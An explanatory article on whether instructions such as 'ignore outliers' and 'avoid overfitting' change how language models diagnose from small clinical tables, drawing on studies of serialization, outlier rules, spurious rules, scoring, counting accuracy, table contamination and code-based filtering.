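# Written instructions about outliers and overfitting when language models diagnose from small clinical tables

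## What do "ignore outliers" and "avoid overfitting" ask of a language model?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. Researchers use them for diagnosis, sometimes from clinical tables in which each row describes a patient and each column records a measurement or a yes/no fact, such as haemoglobin, age or whether the patient is having chemotherapy. The researcher writes the row out in words and adds some guidance, and the model returns a diagnosis, usually with a short explanation.

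Some of the guidance is what a statistics teacher might tell a student: do not rely on outliers, keep the rules general, do not overfit. Each of these instructions is a *written constraint*, meaning that it limits how the model may reach its answer. They may well be good advice, but few people have tested directly whether they change what a model does with clinical tables. Such a test also needs an instruction precise enough to tell whether the model followed it, and "ignore outliers" has at least four possible meanings.

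### From a patient's row to a prompt

The tables are small by the standards of machine learning. *Small Models Are LLM Knowledge Triggers for Medical Tabular Prediction* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now several generations old, on ten public medical tables. Six of the ten hold fewer than 800 patients, and the smallest has 303. *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 315 cancer patients who had a catheter in a vein, 32 of whom developed a clot around it (catheter-related thrombosis).

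A language model reads text, so someone must first convert each spreadsheet row into text, a step called *serialization*. *Transfer Learning of Tabular Data by Finetuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example: "Age is 25. Sex is male." *TabLLM* (2022), an early study of the approach, compared nine formats. Yan and colleagues list the fields with their units and ask for a likelihood of heart disease between 0 and 1. *XAI4LLM* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2024) gave ChatGPT the records of 920 heart patients both as a series of short numeric exchanges and as one long narrative.

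The serialized row is only part of the prompt, the full text that the model receives. *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis*, a review by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), divides a typical prompt into an instruction, context, input data and an indication of the desired output. Written constraints are part of the instruction. Of the 278 studies in the review that used prompts for diagnosis, 194 gave the model no solved cases, which is called zero-shot prompting, and 35 gave it a few.

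*In-context examples* are patients whose data and diagnosis are both given in the prompt. *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025) combines, in one prompt, such examples with a task description and rules mined from the data. Shao and colleagues developed the Reflective Cognitive Architecture (RCA), a system in which a model writes and revises its own diagnostic rules. Its prompts include the mean and percentiles of each numeric feature, separately for patients with and without the disease. The contents of a prompt matter a good deal because a constraint can only affect how the model uses material that is there.

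### A mistyped haemoglobin

An outlier is a value far from the rest of the data. It may be a recording error or a true but rare measurement, and its distance alone is not enough to tell which.

Five invented haemoglobin values, 112, 118, 121, 127 and 135 grams per litre, have a mean of 122.6 and a median, or middle value, of 121. If someone mistypes 135 as 1350, the mean jumps to 365.6, a concentration no living person has, while the median stays at 121. If the error instead turns 112 into 1120, the mean rises to 324.2 and the median only to 127. A statistician worried about typing errors therefore reports the median, because the way it is calculated limits the effect of a single extreme value. The first difference with a written instruction to ignore outliers is that it requests this resistance without specifying a calculation that provides it.

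The typo is realistic. One patient in the thrombosis table of Shao and colleagues has a haemoglobin of 1350, where the average is about 118, and a platelet count of 2300, where the average is about 230. Both values would look ordinary if divided by ten.

A common convention defines outliers using the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter of the data. A value is an outlier if it lies below the lower quartile or above the upper one by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. *Advancing Tabular Stroke Modelling Through a Novel Hybrid Architecture and Feature-Selection Synergy* (2025) applies this rule to a table of stroke patients and controls. The quartiles for average glucose are 77.23 and 113.86, which puts the upper limit at 168.81, and 602 values, about 12% of the table, fall outside the limits, mostly at the top. The study removed them. But very high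 average glucose is a sign of badly controlled diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke, so some of the removed values were probably among the more informative ones in the table.

The convention also fails to flag values that are probably false. In the diabetes table that Shao and colleagues use, the median insulin level among patients with diabetes is 0, and at least a quarter of patients have a triceps skinfold of 0 millimetres. A skinfold can't have zero thickness, and the zeros almost certainly stand for measurements that nobody took. For insulin in the diabetic group, the quartiles are 0 and 168, so the quartile rule's limits are −252 and 420. The rule would therefore accept a false 0 but flag a genuine 430. A model that has learnt to distrust values far from the rest would make the same mistake.

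### Four things "ignore" can mean

Suppose the prompt contains the words "ignore outliers" and the patient with a haemoglobin of 1350 comes up. What should the model do?

A language model told to "ignore outliers" could drop a patient whose values are unusual. That makes some sense when the model is computing averages from past cases, but not when it has been asked to diagnose that patient. Even for averages, losing any row hurts when the table has only 315 people.

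A model told to "ignore outliers" could discount the value and decide on the other features. This seems right for the haemoglobin, since 1350 grams per litre is impossible. But a platelet count of 2300, though rare, does occur in certain blood cancers, and clots are partly made of platelets. If the count is true, a model that discounts it discards the most important fact in the record. Both values are in the same row and about ten times the average, and the instruction applies to both.

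The model could repair the values by reading 1350 as 135 and 2300 as 230. This is a reasonable guess because two values in the same record appear to be ten times too high. But if the guess is wrong, the repair makes a dangerously ill patient look normal, and nothing shows that the values were changed.

Or the model could flag the value and recommend that someone check it. This is the safest reading for the patient, but it doesn't determine the prediction, because a model can flag a value and still use it.

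The prompts of Shao and colleagues are more careful than most. They forbid rules that link outliers to the disease, and they instruct the model to keep patients with outliers and judge them by their other features. This amounts to discounting the outlying values rather than dropping the patients. Shao and colleagues add flagging in their discussion of the haemoglobin case, and they state that RCA does not try to distinguish rare true cases from data errors. But the prompts give percentiles without a cut-off for what counts as an outlier. The prompt that produces the diagnosis mentions outliers only in the sentence "Remember there are some outliers in the data" and does not specify what to do about them.

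The in-context examples in the diabetes prompt are also inconsistent. Both example patients have zeros for skinfold and insulin. One explanation lists these "low" values among the reasons against diabetes, while the other describes them as possible data anomalies. A model that imitates its examples could interpret such zeros either way.

Diagnosis often depends on noticing that a number is extreme, and an extreme value may be a sign of disease rather than a typo. For example, high values of D-dimer, a substance the body releases when it breaks down clots, are a warning sign of thrombosis. An instruction not to rely on extreme values therefore needs an exception for those that are clinically meaningful. Writing that exception requires knowing which values those are, which is most of the diagnostic problem.

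### Overfitting when nothing is fitted

A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in the cases it has seen and therefore performs worse on new patients. In ordinary statistics, a fitting program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions match the data. With enough weights and few enough patients, the program will match everything, so the weights will also encode the noise. The standard remedies limit the program mechanically, by penalizing large weights or capping the depth of a decision tree (a flow chart of yes/no questions).

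Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, show what such a cap buys. In their system an LLM proposes simple rules, each a single question about one feature, and an ordinary algorithm arranges them into a tree. For K candidate rules, a tree of depth d and n patients, they derive a bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new patients exceeds the error on the patients seen by no more than

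√( 2 · [ (2^d − 1) · log K + log(2/δ) ] / n ).

With ten rules, depth 3, δ = 0.05 and 249 patients (the training share of a 415-patient table under a 3:1:1 split), the bound is about 0.40. This guarantees only that the true error is at most 40 percentage points higher than the training error. With four patients, the bound exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. Real gaps are usually much smaller, and Qiu and colleagues concede that the bound is loose for tiny samples. It is still useful for showing that the risk of fitting chance patterns rises with depth and the number of candidate rules, and falls with the number of patients. A list of rules in free prose has no depth limit and no fixed set of candidates.

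*TabLLM* trained its model, the 11-billion-parameter T0, on the few labelled cases, so the model could overfit in the ordinary sense. Prompting alone leaves the weights unchanged. A prompted model can still fit chance patterns in the cases it receives, but only in the rules it writes down or in how it uses the examples in its prompt.

When the prompt contains no cases, the model has nothing to overfit to. It answers from what it learnt in training and relies heavily on the column names. Qiu and colleagues asked four LLMs to classify patients with glioma, a brain tumour, with no labelled examples. DeepSeek-V3 scored 89% with the feature names and task description and 34% without them. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 85.5% to 33%, but Gemma-2-27B gained four points. On a breast cancer table, the names made little difference to any of the four models.

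The rule-writing prompt of Qiu and colleagues includes the instruction "Avoid overfitting to noise", but it gives the model only feature names, types and descriptions. They left out patient data deliberately, partly for privacy, so the prompt contains no noise to fit. At most, the instruction can nudge the model towards round thresholds, and a neighbouring line about overly precise cut-offs already serves that purpose.

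Other prompts contain similar warnings but give the model different material to work from. The prompt in *Zero-Shot Tabular Learning via Hypergraph Reasoning with LLMs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asks for conditions "general enough to apply to unseen rows" and warns the model against memorizing the examples. Those examples omit the disease column, so the model could copy odd value ranges from them but cannot pick up a false link between a feature and a disease. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) uses diagnostic rules to generate artificial patients. Its prompt has the model merge rules from decision trees that were already trained, so any overfitting is already in the rules the model receives. The prompts of Shao and colleagues ask for rules "general enough for any patients" and include labelled patients that the model has just got wrong. The warning is most relevant there,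 but also hardest to follow, because the quickest way to correct a mistake about one patient is to write a rule about that patient.

Their example of such a rule is to predict no thrombosis if the ratio of granulocytes to lymphocytes (two kinds of white blood cell) is between 0.9 and 1.0 and D-dimer is between 0.4 and 0.6. The rule fits the patient who prompted it, whose values were 0.94 and 0.58, but hardly anyone else. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports a related behaviour in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which sometimes writes a separate case for each demonstration in a visual puzzle when one principle would cover them all. Even if every case is accurate, the list doesn't help with a new puzzle. Colour puzzles are very different from blood tests, but a list with one rule per patient would fail in the same way.

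Overfitting to the examples in a prompt is harder to see because it isn't written down anywhere. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with and without eight labelled patients in the prompt. The examples raised the score on two of the ten tables, left it unchanged on four and lowered it on four, including the COVID-19 table, where it fell from 82.60 to 77.63. The model may sometimes have relied too heavily on the eight patients, or the longer prompts may have confused an old model. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. Nazary and colleagues found that examples helped ChatGPT when they came with hints from conventional models about which features matter.

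### How easily chance produces a rule

A *spurious rule* fits the observed cases by chance and does not hold for new patients. Such rules are almost unavoidable when a table has few patients and a moderate number of columns.

Suppose a model compares four patients who all have the disease and looks for what they have in common. The table has 11 yes/no features, none of which has anything to do with the disease. (The thrombosis table of Shao and colleagues happens to have 11 categorical features, though some of theirs surely matter.) Assume that each feature is "yes" for half of all patients and that the features are independent of one another. Whatever value the first patient has, each of the other three matches it with probability 1/2, so all four agree on a given feature with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8. They fail to agree on any of the 11 with probability (7/8)¹¹, about 23%. At least one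 irrelevant feature is therefore common to all four patients with probability

1 − (7/8)¹¹ ≈ 77%.

On average there will be 11/8, or about 1.4, such features. A model that reports "all four patients are male" has made a true observation with no diagnostic value.

An even split gives the lowest chance that four patients match on a feature. If nine patients in ten have the same value, as is likely for a column such as "gastric cancer", four patients match about 66% of the time. Correlated features would also change the total.

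Showing the model healthy patients as well helps. With eight labelled cases, an irrelevant feature has a 1/128 chance of matching the diagnosis in all of them, and the chance that at least one of 11 such features does so is about 8%. But medical rules have exceptions, and a model that allows for exceptions will accept a feature that matches in seven of the eight cases. The chance that at least one irrelevant feature matches in at least seven is 55%.

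The instruction to "keep the rules general" works against the narrow rule about one patient's white cells, but its wording does little to exclude a broad coincidence. "Male patients develop thrombosis" is short, has no fussy thresholds, and is as general as a rule can be. It has the same form as "a glucose of 125 or more means diabetes", a split that appears in one of the decision trees of Qiu and colleagues and agrees with ordinary medical knowledge. Only medical knowledge or data from more patients can show that the rule about male patients is a coincidence.

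### Scoring a small and lopsided table

Testing whether "performance falls on new patients" requires a measure of performance, and accuracy, the obvious choice, can be misleading. In the thrombosis table, 283 of the 315 patients have no clot, so a program that always answers "no clot" is right for 89.8% of them. The accuracy obtained by giving every patient the more common diagnosis is called the *majority-class baseline*, and a model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with this baseline. In the stroke table that Yan and colleagues use, which has one positive case for every 25 negative ones, the baseline is about 96%. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports both figures for four language models. On a hepatitis C table, the baseline is 0.867 and none of the models reaches it, the best scoring 0.865. On the Pima diabetes table, where the baseline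 is 0.651, all four exceed it by between two and eight percentage points.

A *confusion matrix* shows more. It counts four kinds of patient: sick ones whom the model calls sick (true positives, TP), healthy ones whom it calls healthy (true negatives, TN), healthy ones whom it calls sick (false positives, FP) and sick ones whom it misses (false negatives, FN). Nazary and colleagues give special attention to the last group because a missed heart risk can do more harm than a false alarm. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which Shao and colleagues report next to accuracy, condenses all four counts into one number:

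MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no better than chance. For the program that always answers "no clot", the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

Suppose a model is tested on 63 patients, a fifth of the thrombosis table, and 6 of them have clots. The model finds 2 of the 6 and raises 6 false alarms. Its accuracy is 53/63, or 84%, which is worse than the 90% one gets by always answering "no". Its MCC is 0.20, so it does somewhat better than chance. If it found one more of the six, its MCC would rise to 0.33, so a difference between two prompts on a table of this size may come from a single patient.

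The most general rule for the thrombosis table is the baseline prediction that nobody has a clot. It applies to every patient, contains no suspicious threshold and is right nine times out of ten. A model that followed the instruction to "keep the rules general" could move towards this rule, which would raise the model's accuracy.

### What would count as obeying

*Compliance* means that the model's predictions or rules change as the written constraint requires. A constraint can affect three things worth distinguishing: what the model mentions, what its written rules contain, and what it predicts.

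Readers can check whether the output mentions outliers. In the haemoglobin case, RCA's explanation calls both values clear outliers, attributes them to likely data entry errors or extreme physiology, and advises verification. This explanation does not by itself show that the model followed the instruction, because a model can write that it set a number aside and still have used it.

Checking written rules takes more work, but most of it needs only the text of the rules and a spreadsheet. One can check whether any rule treats an extreme value as a sign for or against the disease, whether any rule has a range so narrow that it fits one patient, and how many patients each rule covers. Lee and colleagues found that on their diabetes table, the rules that predict the diagnosis cover 32.9% of the patients on average, while the rules that sort patients into related groups cover only 10.5%, although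 both prompts contain nearly the same sentence about being general enough for unseen rows. The group prompt allows up to four conditions at once and calls for distinct groups, which probably explains the difference. Whatever the cause, the sentence did not determine how general the rules were. Measuring its effect would require deleting it and generating the rules again. Reading the rules also cannot settle whether a broad rule is spurious, which has to be tested on patients the model has not seen.

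A prediction doesn't show whether the model followed the instruction to ignore outliers. RCA correctly predicted no thrombosis for the patient with a haemoglobin of 1350, but nine patients in ten have no thrombosis, so this was the likely answer however the model handled the number. Shao and colleagues add that other methods often went wrong on the same record. This makes the case more suggestive, but those methods differ from RCA in far more than the instruction about outliers. A direct test is to run the model on the same patient with a haemoglobin of 135 and of 1350, with and without the instruction, and compare the diagnoses. The test needs enough patients and repeats to rule out chance. The runs without the instruction matter most, because a model that doesn't use haemoglobin to predict thrombosis will give the same answer for both values whether or not it is told to ignore outliers.

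## Can language models read a small numeric table well enough to comply, and does code help?

Suppose a prompt tells a model to ignore outliers, but the model's diagnosis changes when a patient's haemoglobin is changed from 135 to 1350. The model may have disregarded the instruction, or it may have been unable to follow it because it did not recognise 1350 as unusual. The output looks the same either way. A clearer instruction might help in the first case but won't in the second.

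How hard an instruction is to follow depends on the rest of the prompt. If the prompt gives one patient and a column labelled "haemoglobin", a model only has to compare a number with a range it learnt in training or with percentiles in the prompt. If the prompt gives thirty patients and no summary, the model has to work out the usual range itself. "Keep the rules general" is harder still, because the model must estimate a trend across patients and judge how many of them a rule covers. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested whether a model can pick up a trend, and *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (Klang, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can count. Neither study asked a model to find an outlier, so both give only indirect evidence about whether models can follow these instructions.

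### Trends in columns without names

Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, three plain-text tables: the features of some labelled cases, their labels, and the features of new cases. The model had to label all the new cases in one reply, without running code. The column headings were 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the model could not use medical knowledge as it could with a heading like "D-dimer".

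The researchers started with 19 small tables and dropped four that the model seemed to have memorised and four on which no standard classifier beat the majority-class baseline, which always guesses the most common label. That left 11 tables, three of them medical (Parkinson's disease, disorders of the spine and skin diseases). They trained eight standard classifiers on the same cases, including logistic regression, which gives each column a weight and adds up the results, and nearest neighbours, which gives a new case the label of the known cases most like it. On a scale where 0 is the majority-class baseline and 1 is the best standard classifier for each table, the model averaged 0.42.

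Garnelo and Czarnecki then looked for the cause by changing the data in one way at a time. To test whether the classes overlapped too much, they shifted one class until it was completely separate from the other. All the standard classifiers succeeded, but the model got only about 40% of the way from the baseline to full accuracy. To test whether the text format hid the columns, they added the answer as an extra column among as many as 60 others, and the model nearly always found and copied it. Rounding every number to one decimal place made no difference, and neither did asking for a half or a quarter as many labels per reply.

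The number of columns did make a difference. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the original columns with random mixtures of them and varied how many the model received. More mixtures preserve more of the information, and the standard classifiers held steady or improved as the number grew. But the model got worse, and beyond about 16 columns it did no better than the majority-class baseline on most tables.

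Their cleanest demonstration uses artificial points with only two coordinates, x and y. They expanded each point to as many as 64 columns, where column j is simply

z_j = a_j · x + b_j · y

for random numbers a_j and b_j. The extra columns add nothing new and take nothing away. The standard classifiers coped, and the model's score fell quickly.

These results may not carry over to blood tests. A random mixture spreads the signal thinly over every column, whereas in a clinical table one column, such as D-dimer, may hold much of it. The trend on the 11 benchmark tables is also weak, with a correlation of −0.21 between the number of columns and the score. The experiments on columns used a single model, and Garnelo and Czarnecki do not determine the mechanism. They recommend models built for tables over general language models, and Garnelo's company builds such models. Still, the thrombosis table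 of Shao and colleagues has 11 categorical features and several blood values, which is not far from the width at which Claude did no better than the baseline.

With only two columns, where the model did well, its predictions resembled those of a distance-based method. They matched a rule that copies the label of the closest case on 91% of the points tested, and a smoother distance-based method matched slightly more often. Copying the closest case is a well-known way to overfit, since one mislabelled or unusual patient determines the diagnosis for everyone nearby. If a model treats the patients in its prompt like this, then "do not overfit" means consulting more neighbours. Garnelo and Czarnecki did not test such an instruction. On the wider tables, they could not find any standard method that resembled the model. The best of 252 variants agreed with it on only 64.8% of predictions. Without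 a description of the model's procedure, nobody can predict how a written constraint would change it.

### Counting emergency patients

Klang and colleagues tested models on counting table rows, a much simpler task than diagnosis. They drew tables of 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns from 50,000 emergency-department visits in a New York hospital group. In the counting task, the model reported how many rows met one condition. In the filtering task, it reported how many met several conditions, at least one of which excluded patients. Some prompts asked directly for the number, and others asked the model to reason step by step first. Each combination of model, task and prompt was tested on 1,250 tables.

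They tested nine models and tabulated accuracy for seven. The four that received both kinds of prompt scored as follows.

| Model | Counting, direct | Counting, step by step | Filtering, direct | Filtering, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 77.6% | 49.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4% | 70.4% | 46.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.0% | 72.3% | 35.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 42.4% | 21.9% | 35.8% |

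Reasoning step by step helped in every case, but the models still did worse on longer tables. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest. These are older models, and current ones may well count better.

Extra rows hurt performance far more than extra columns, the reverse of what Garnelo and Czarnecki found, probably because the tasks differ. Counting requires a model to keep a running total down the rows but lets it ignore most columns, while prediction requires it to combine the columns. Writing a general diagnostic rule requires both counting and combining columns, because the model must find a combination of features that matters and then count how many patients it fits.

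Shao and colleagues warn against the narrow rule about white cells and D-dimer. A model could notice that the rule is too narrow by counting the patients it covers, which is a filtering task. GPT-4o got such counts wrong about a quarter of the time on tables of at most 25 patients, and the thrombosis table has 315. A model that miscounts could write a rule for one patient by mistake, and a stricter instruction to keep rules general would not correct its counting.

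Klang and colleagues also had the models write Python code for the filtering task, which the researchers then ran. GPT-4o and the Qwen models were nearly perfect. Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the four at filtering step by step, returned its code in the wrong format 98% of the time, and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made the same error in 34% to 50% of attempts. This part of the study covered only 50 attempts per model, but the gain was large for the models that returned usable code. That makes sense because a program counts rows the same way whatever the size of the table.

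### When the columns have names

Real clinical prompts name their columns, which makes a difference. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with conventional methods at predicting death, readmission and length of stay from hospital records, so this too is evidence from a related task rather than diagnosis. It scored the models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), where random guessing gets 50%. For predicting death, AUROC is the chance that a patient who died received a higher risk score than one who survived.

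On Boston hospital records with 17 physiological variables, GPT-4o scored 86.0% when its prompt included careful formatting and in-context learning, and 76.2% without the in-context learning. The conventional model that did best with ten training examples scored 80.0%, and it reached 94.3% when trained on the full set of 8,750 patients. GPT-4o therefore did better only when training data were scarce and its prompt included in-context learning. On a table of COVID-19 patients from Wuhan, one conventional method reached 99.4% with ten examples, which left language models almost no room to do better.

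Models that predicted well did not always read the records accurately. Five clinicians rated the models' reasoning on structured records, giving it 3.4 out of 5 for accuracy and safety when the task was predicting death. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the models sometimes misreading or making up details from the dense numbers. Such a model could report that it set aside an outlying platelet count but get the count wrong.

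Older models did worse. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with a small conventional network trained on 80% of each table. The small network scored higher on all ten medical tables, with 84.7 against 73.1 on the Pima diabetes data. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step left its score unchanged on eight tables and lowered it on the other two. Intermediate steps help with counting because each one brings the model closer to the answer. Diagnosis from eight blood tests and measurements has no such steps, or at least GPT-3.5 did not find them.

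*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* bears on whether training on tables could supply the missing skill. It examines Tabula-8B, a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B that its developers trained further on about four million tables. The study also trained the same base model on 50,000 general instructions that included no tables. Across 119 classification tasks, average accuracy was 47.7% for the base model, 58.6% for the instruction-trained version and 63.5% for Tabula-8B. The instruction-trained version thus reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy.

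That percentage is less impressive than it sounds. The untrained base model already recovers 75%. The reported margins over the majority-class baseline imply a baseline of about 57%, so a program that always gives the most common answer would recover about 90% without using the table. On tasks with two possible answers, Tabula-8B's median gain over the baseline was 2.5 percentage points, and on a stroke table it scored 94.9%, exactly the baseline. The comparison does show that much of the improvement came from learning to answer in the requested form, which a model may do perfectly while making almost no use of the patient's values.

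Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on another. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had four models predict various columns of 31 tables without labelled examples. For GPT-4o-mini, which table a task came from explained only 19% of the variation in performance, so how well it predicted one column was a poor guide to how well it would predict another in the same table. The models' own estimates of how well they would do were also comparatively unreliable. A research team therefore has to test a model on the specific diagnosis and columns it plans to use.

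### Tables the model may already know

Even a good score on the right table can mislead, because many medical tables have been on the web for decades. If the table was in a model's training data, the model may recall a patient's diagnosis, or at least some regularities of the data, without using the prompt. Researchers call this *contamination*. In a test of written constraints, a model that recalls the diagnosis might give it regardless of the haemoglobin value or the instruction, and so appear to have ignored the outlier as told.

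Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether Claude had memorised tables by removing every case of one class from the labelled examples and then asking it to label those cases. A method that learns only from the examples must score zero because the correct label never appears in them, and all eight standard classifiers did. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for a well-known breast cancer table and for Iris, a classic table of flower measurements, and most of them for two others. The columns had no names, so removing column names is not enough to prevent the model from recognising a well-known table.

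However, the trick may overstate memorisation when there are only two classes. The study's standard prompt mentions class 0 and class 1. If the probe used that prompt, a model given only benign tumours as examples could detect that the new ones look different and label them class 1 without having memorised the data. Iris has three classes, so the missing label is harder to guess this way.

An older way to check for memorisation is to ask the model to reproduce the data. Bordt and colleagues' tests ask it to continue a table from its first rows, to complete a row or its first token (the first chunk of text), or to fill in a missing feature. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, they found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised several popular tables word for word, including all of Iris. Accuracy fell by six percentage points when they altered the tables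 enough to stop the models relying on memory. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on smaller and open-weight models and found them too coarse. One 32-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 182 of 250 Iris rows, but no model completed a single row of Adult, a census table almost as famous.

Silvestri and colleagues test models with two kinds of multiple-choice question. In the first, the model receives a row with a fifth of its columns hidden and picks the true values from five options. In the second, it picks the one genuine row out of five. They favour rows with rare combinations of values, which are harder to guess from general patterns. They also repeat the questions on two altered copies of the table. One copy shuffles each column separately, which keeps the distribution of every feature but breaks up each patient's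 combination of values. The other replaces names and categories with codes. Better performance on the real rows than on the shuffled ones suggests that the model has learned actual combinations of values.

They report results for six open-weight models, from Mistral-7B to Llama-70B. All six showed signs of contamination on the Adult dataset and the Titanic passenger list, five on a credit table, four on Iris, and none on the Pima diabetes table.

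This is only mildly reassuring about the Pima data. Silvestri and colleagues stress that their method can show contamination but never its absence, and they found stronger signs of it in larger models. They did not test the much larger commercial models that many researchers use for diagnosis. A positive result is also ambiguous, because the model only has to beat random guessing. Someone who had never seen the Titanic list could do that by knowing which fares went with which class of cabin.

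Contamination can also come from other tables that contain the same data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* reports that Tabula-8B's training data included all 753 rows of a table on women's employment, with the answers, under slightly different column names, so a search for the exact names would have missed them. Using a private hospital table that was never online avoids most of this problem.

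### Putting the constraint into code

If models struggle to find extreme values or to count, a researcher can handle outliers with a few lines of code before converting the patient's row to text. The model then doesn't have to detect outliers or follow instructions about them, because a value such as 1350 never appears in its prompt.

The five haemoglobin values with the typing error were 112, 118, 121, 127 and 1350. A *range check* compares each value with fixed limits chosen by a clinician. If the upper limit is 250 grams per litre, for example, the code replaces 1350 with "not available" and keeps the patient. *Clipping* moves the value to the nearest limit instead. The quartiles here are 118 and 127, so the quartile rule sets the upper limit at 140.5, and the model receives 140.5 as the patient's haemoglobin. This is close to the true value of 135, but clipping would badly distort a value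 that really was extreme. With the glucose limit of 168.81 from the stroke table, for example, patients with glucose values of 170 and 270 would both be recorded as 168.81.

The choice of calculation matters more than it seems to. Many people flag a value if it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. On these five values the rule misses 1350 altogether, because the error inflates the standard deviation to 550 and ends up only 1.79 standard deviations away. In any set of n values, none can lie further from the mean than

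(n − 1) / √n

standard deviations. For ten values this is 2.85, so the three-deviation rule can never flag anything among ten patients or fewer. For 315 patients the maximum is 17.7. *ClinicRealm* removed values more than 10,000 standard deviations from the mean. If Zhu and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation from the same uncleaned values, such a filter could not remove anything from a column with fewer than about 100 million entries. It can work only if those figures come from cleaner data. Code does exactly what someone wrote, which is its advantage over a sentence in a prompt and also means that a useless threshold fails silently.

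*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (Akella, Narayanam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding errors in tables. A statistical filter first separates ordinary rows, or *inliers*, from rows with too many unusual cells. The language model Gemma-3-12B then uses mainly the inliers to write rules describing valid data, and a second model turns each rule into a Python function that checks the table.

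To test the system, Akella and colleagues took ten clean tables and corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells with typing errors, missing values, swapped cells and random noise. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged cells that are wrong with the share of wrong cells that are flagged. They then repeated all the tests with the filter off.

At 30% noise, F1 was lower without the filter on all ten tables, but the size of the drop varied widely. F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.04 on a soil-moisture table, from 0.91 to 0.32 on an aerodynamics table, and from 0.89 to 0.72 on a breast cancer table, the only one about a disease. On four tables it fell by 0.02 or less. At 10% noise the filter made less difference, and on one table of smartphone sensor readings the system did better without it (0.51 without, 0.42 with).

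This is fairly close to what "do not rely on outliers" is meant to achieve when a model writes diagnostic rules, and it shows that removing odd rows beforehand can help a lot when the data are very dirty. But F1 here measures how well planted errors are detected, not how well rules diagnose patients, and few hospital tables have errors in three cells out of ten. Akella and colleagues also did not compare the filter with a written instruction not to rely on outliers, so we don't know from this experiment whether the instruction would have worked as well.

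Their rules also show signs of overfitting. In one case, the model wrote a rule that gender must be "Male" or "Female" and another that also allowed "Other". Akella and colleagues attribute such contradictions to sampling, because one sample may contain only two of the values. They added an automatic review in which Gemma itself labels bad rules, including rules that are too specific, such as a latitude that must lie between 40.71271 and 40.71279. Code can do part of this review more reliably. For example, it can count how many patients each diagnostic rule covers and reject any rule that covers fewer than ten. This check would reject the rule about one patient's white cells but accept "male patients develop thrombosis".

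Researchers who want to know whether the written instruction works should test it separately from code that filters outliers. If code has already removed the outlier, a stable diagnosis shows that the filter worked but doesn't test the instruction.

### What code cannot know

A range check cannot show whether the platelet count of 2300 is real or a typing error, because patients with certain blood cancers can have counts that high. Any upper limit would either keep both the real counts and the error or delete both.

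Evidence about a doubtful value can come from the laboratory's original report, a repeat sample, or sometimes the rest of the row. Code can find rows in which several values are about ten times too high and list them for someone to check. Until then, the team still has to decide what to give the model, and marking the value as doubtful at least shows that it may be wrong.

Many errors don't produce extreme values. If a clerk swaps the haemoglobin values of two patients, both can still look ordinary. In the tests of Akella and colleagues, a detector based on the quartile rule scored at or near zero on almost every corrupted table. This is probably due largely to the kinds of error they planted, since a missing entry or a swapped cell need not be an extreme value. The insulin zeros in the diabetes data are easier to handle. Once someone who knows what insulin is has decided that the zeros are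 missing values, one line of code can treat them that way.

Filtering out whole patients is also risky when few patients in the table have the disease. Suppose a filter removes the most unusual tenth of the 315 patients in the thrombosis table, and patients with clots are three times as likely as the others to look unusual, which is plausible because disease disturbs blood values. The filter would then discard about eight of the 32 patients with clots, so the model would write its rules from cleaner data but without a quarter of the clot cases.

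## Do models disregard information when told to?

A written instruction could avoid that loss. The patient's record stays in the table, and if the model follows the instruction, it discounts only the doubtful value.

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of diagnoses from the same clinical rows with and without a sentence about outliers or overfitting, though a hard-to-find one may exist. The prompts of Shao and colleagues contain several such sentences, including one that tells the model to add a way of identifying outliers to its rules. Akella and colleagues switched a statistical filter on and off, rather than a written instruction.

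The closest test of written instructions on tables is *TABLET* (2023), a benchmark that pairs prediction tasks with advice on how to solve them. It includes a check that flips the instructions and counts how often Flan-T5 11b and Tk-Instruct 11b, two small models of that time, still predict the same class. *TABLET* also reports that instructions improved predictions overall, but many of them came from models trained on the data and so contained information about the classes, which "ignore outliers" does not. Flipping could also be used to test instructions about outliers. If patients with extreme values get the same diagnoses under "rely on outliers" as under "do not rely on outliers", the instruction probably has no effect.

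The remaining evidence comes from similar tasks: arithmetic problems, medical exam questions, and decisions about job applicants and borrowers.

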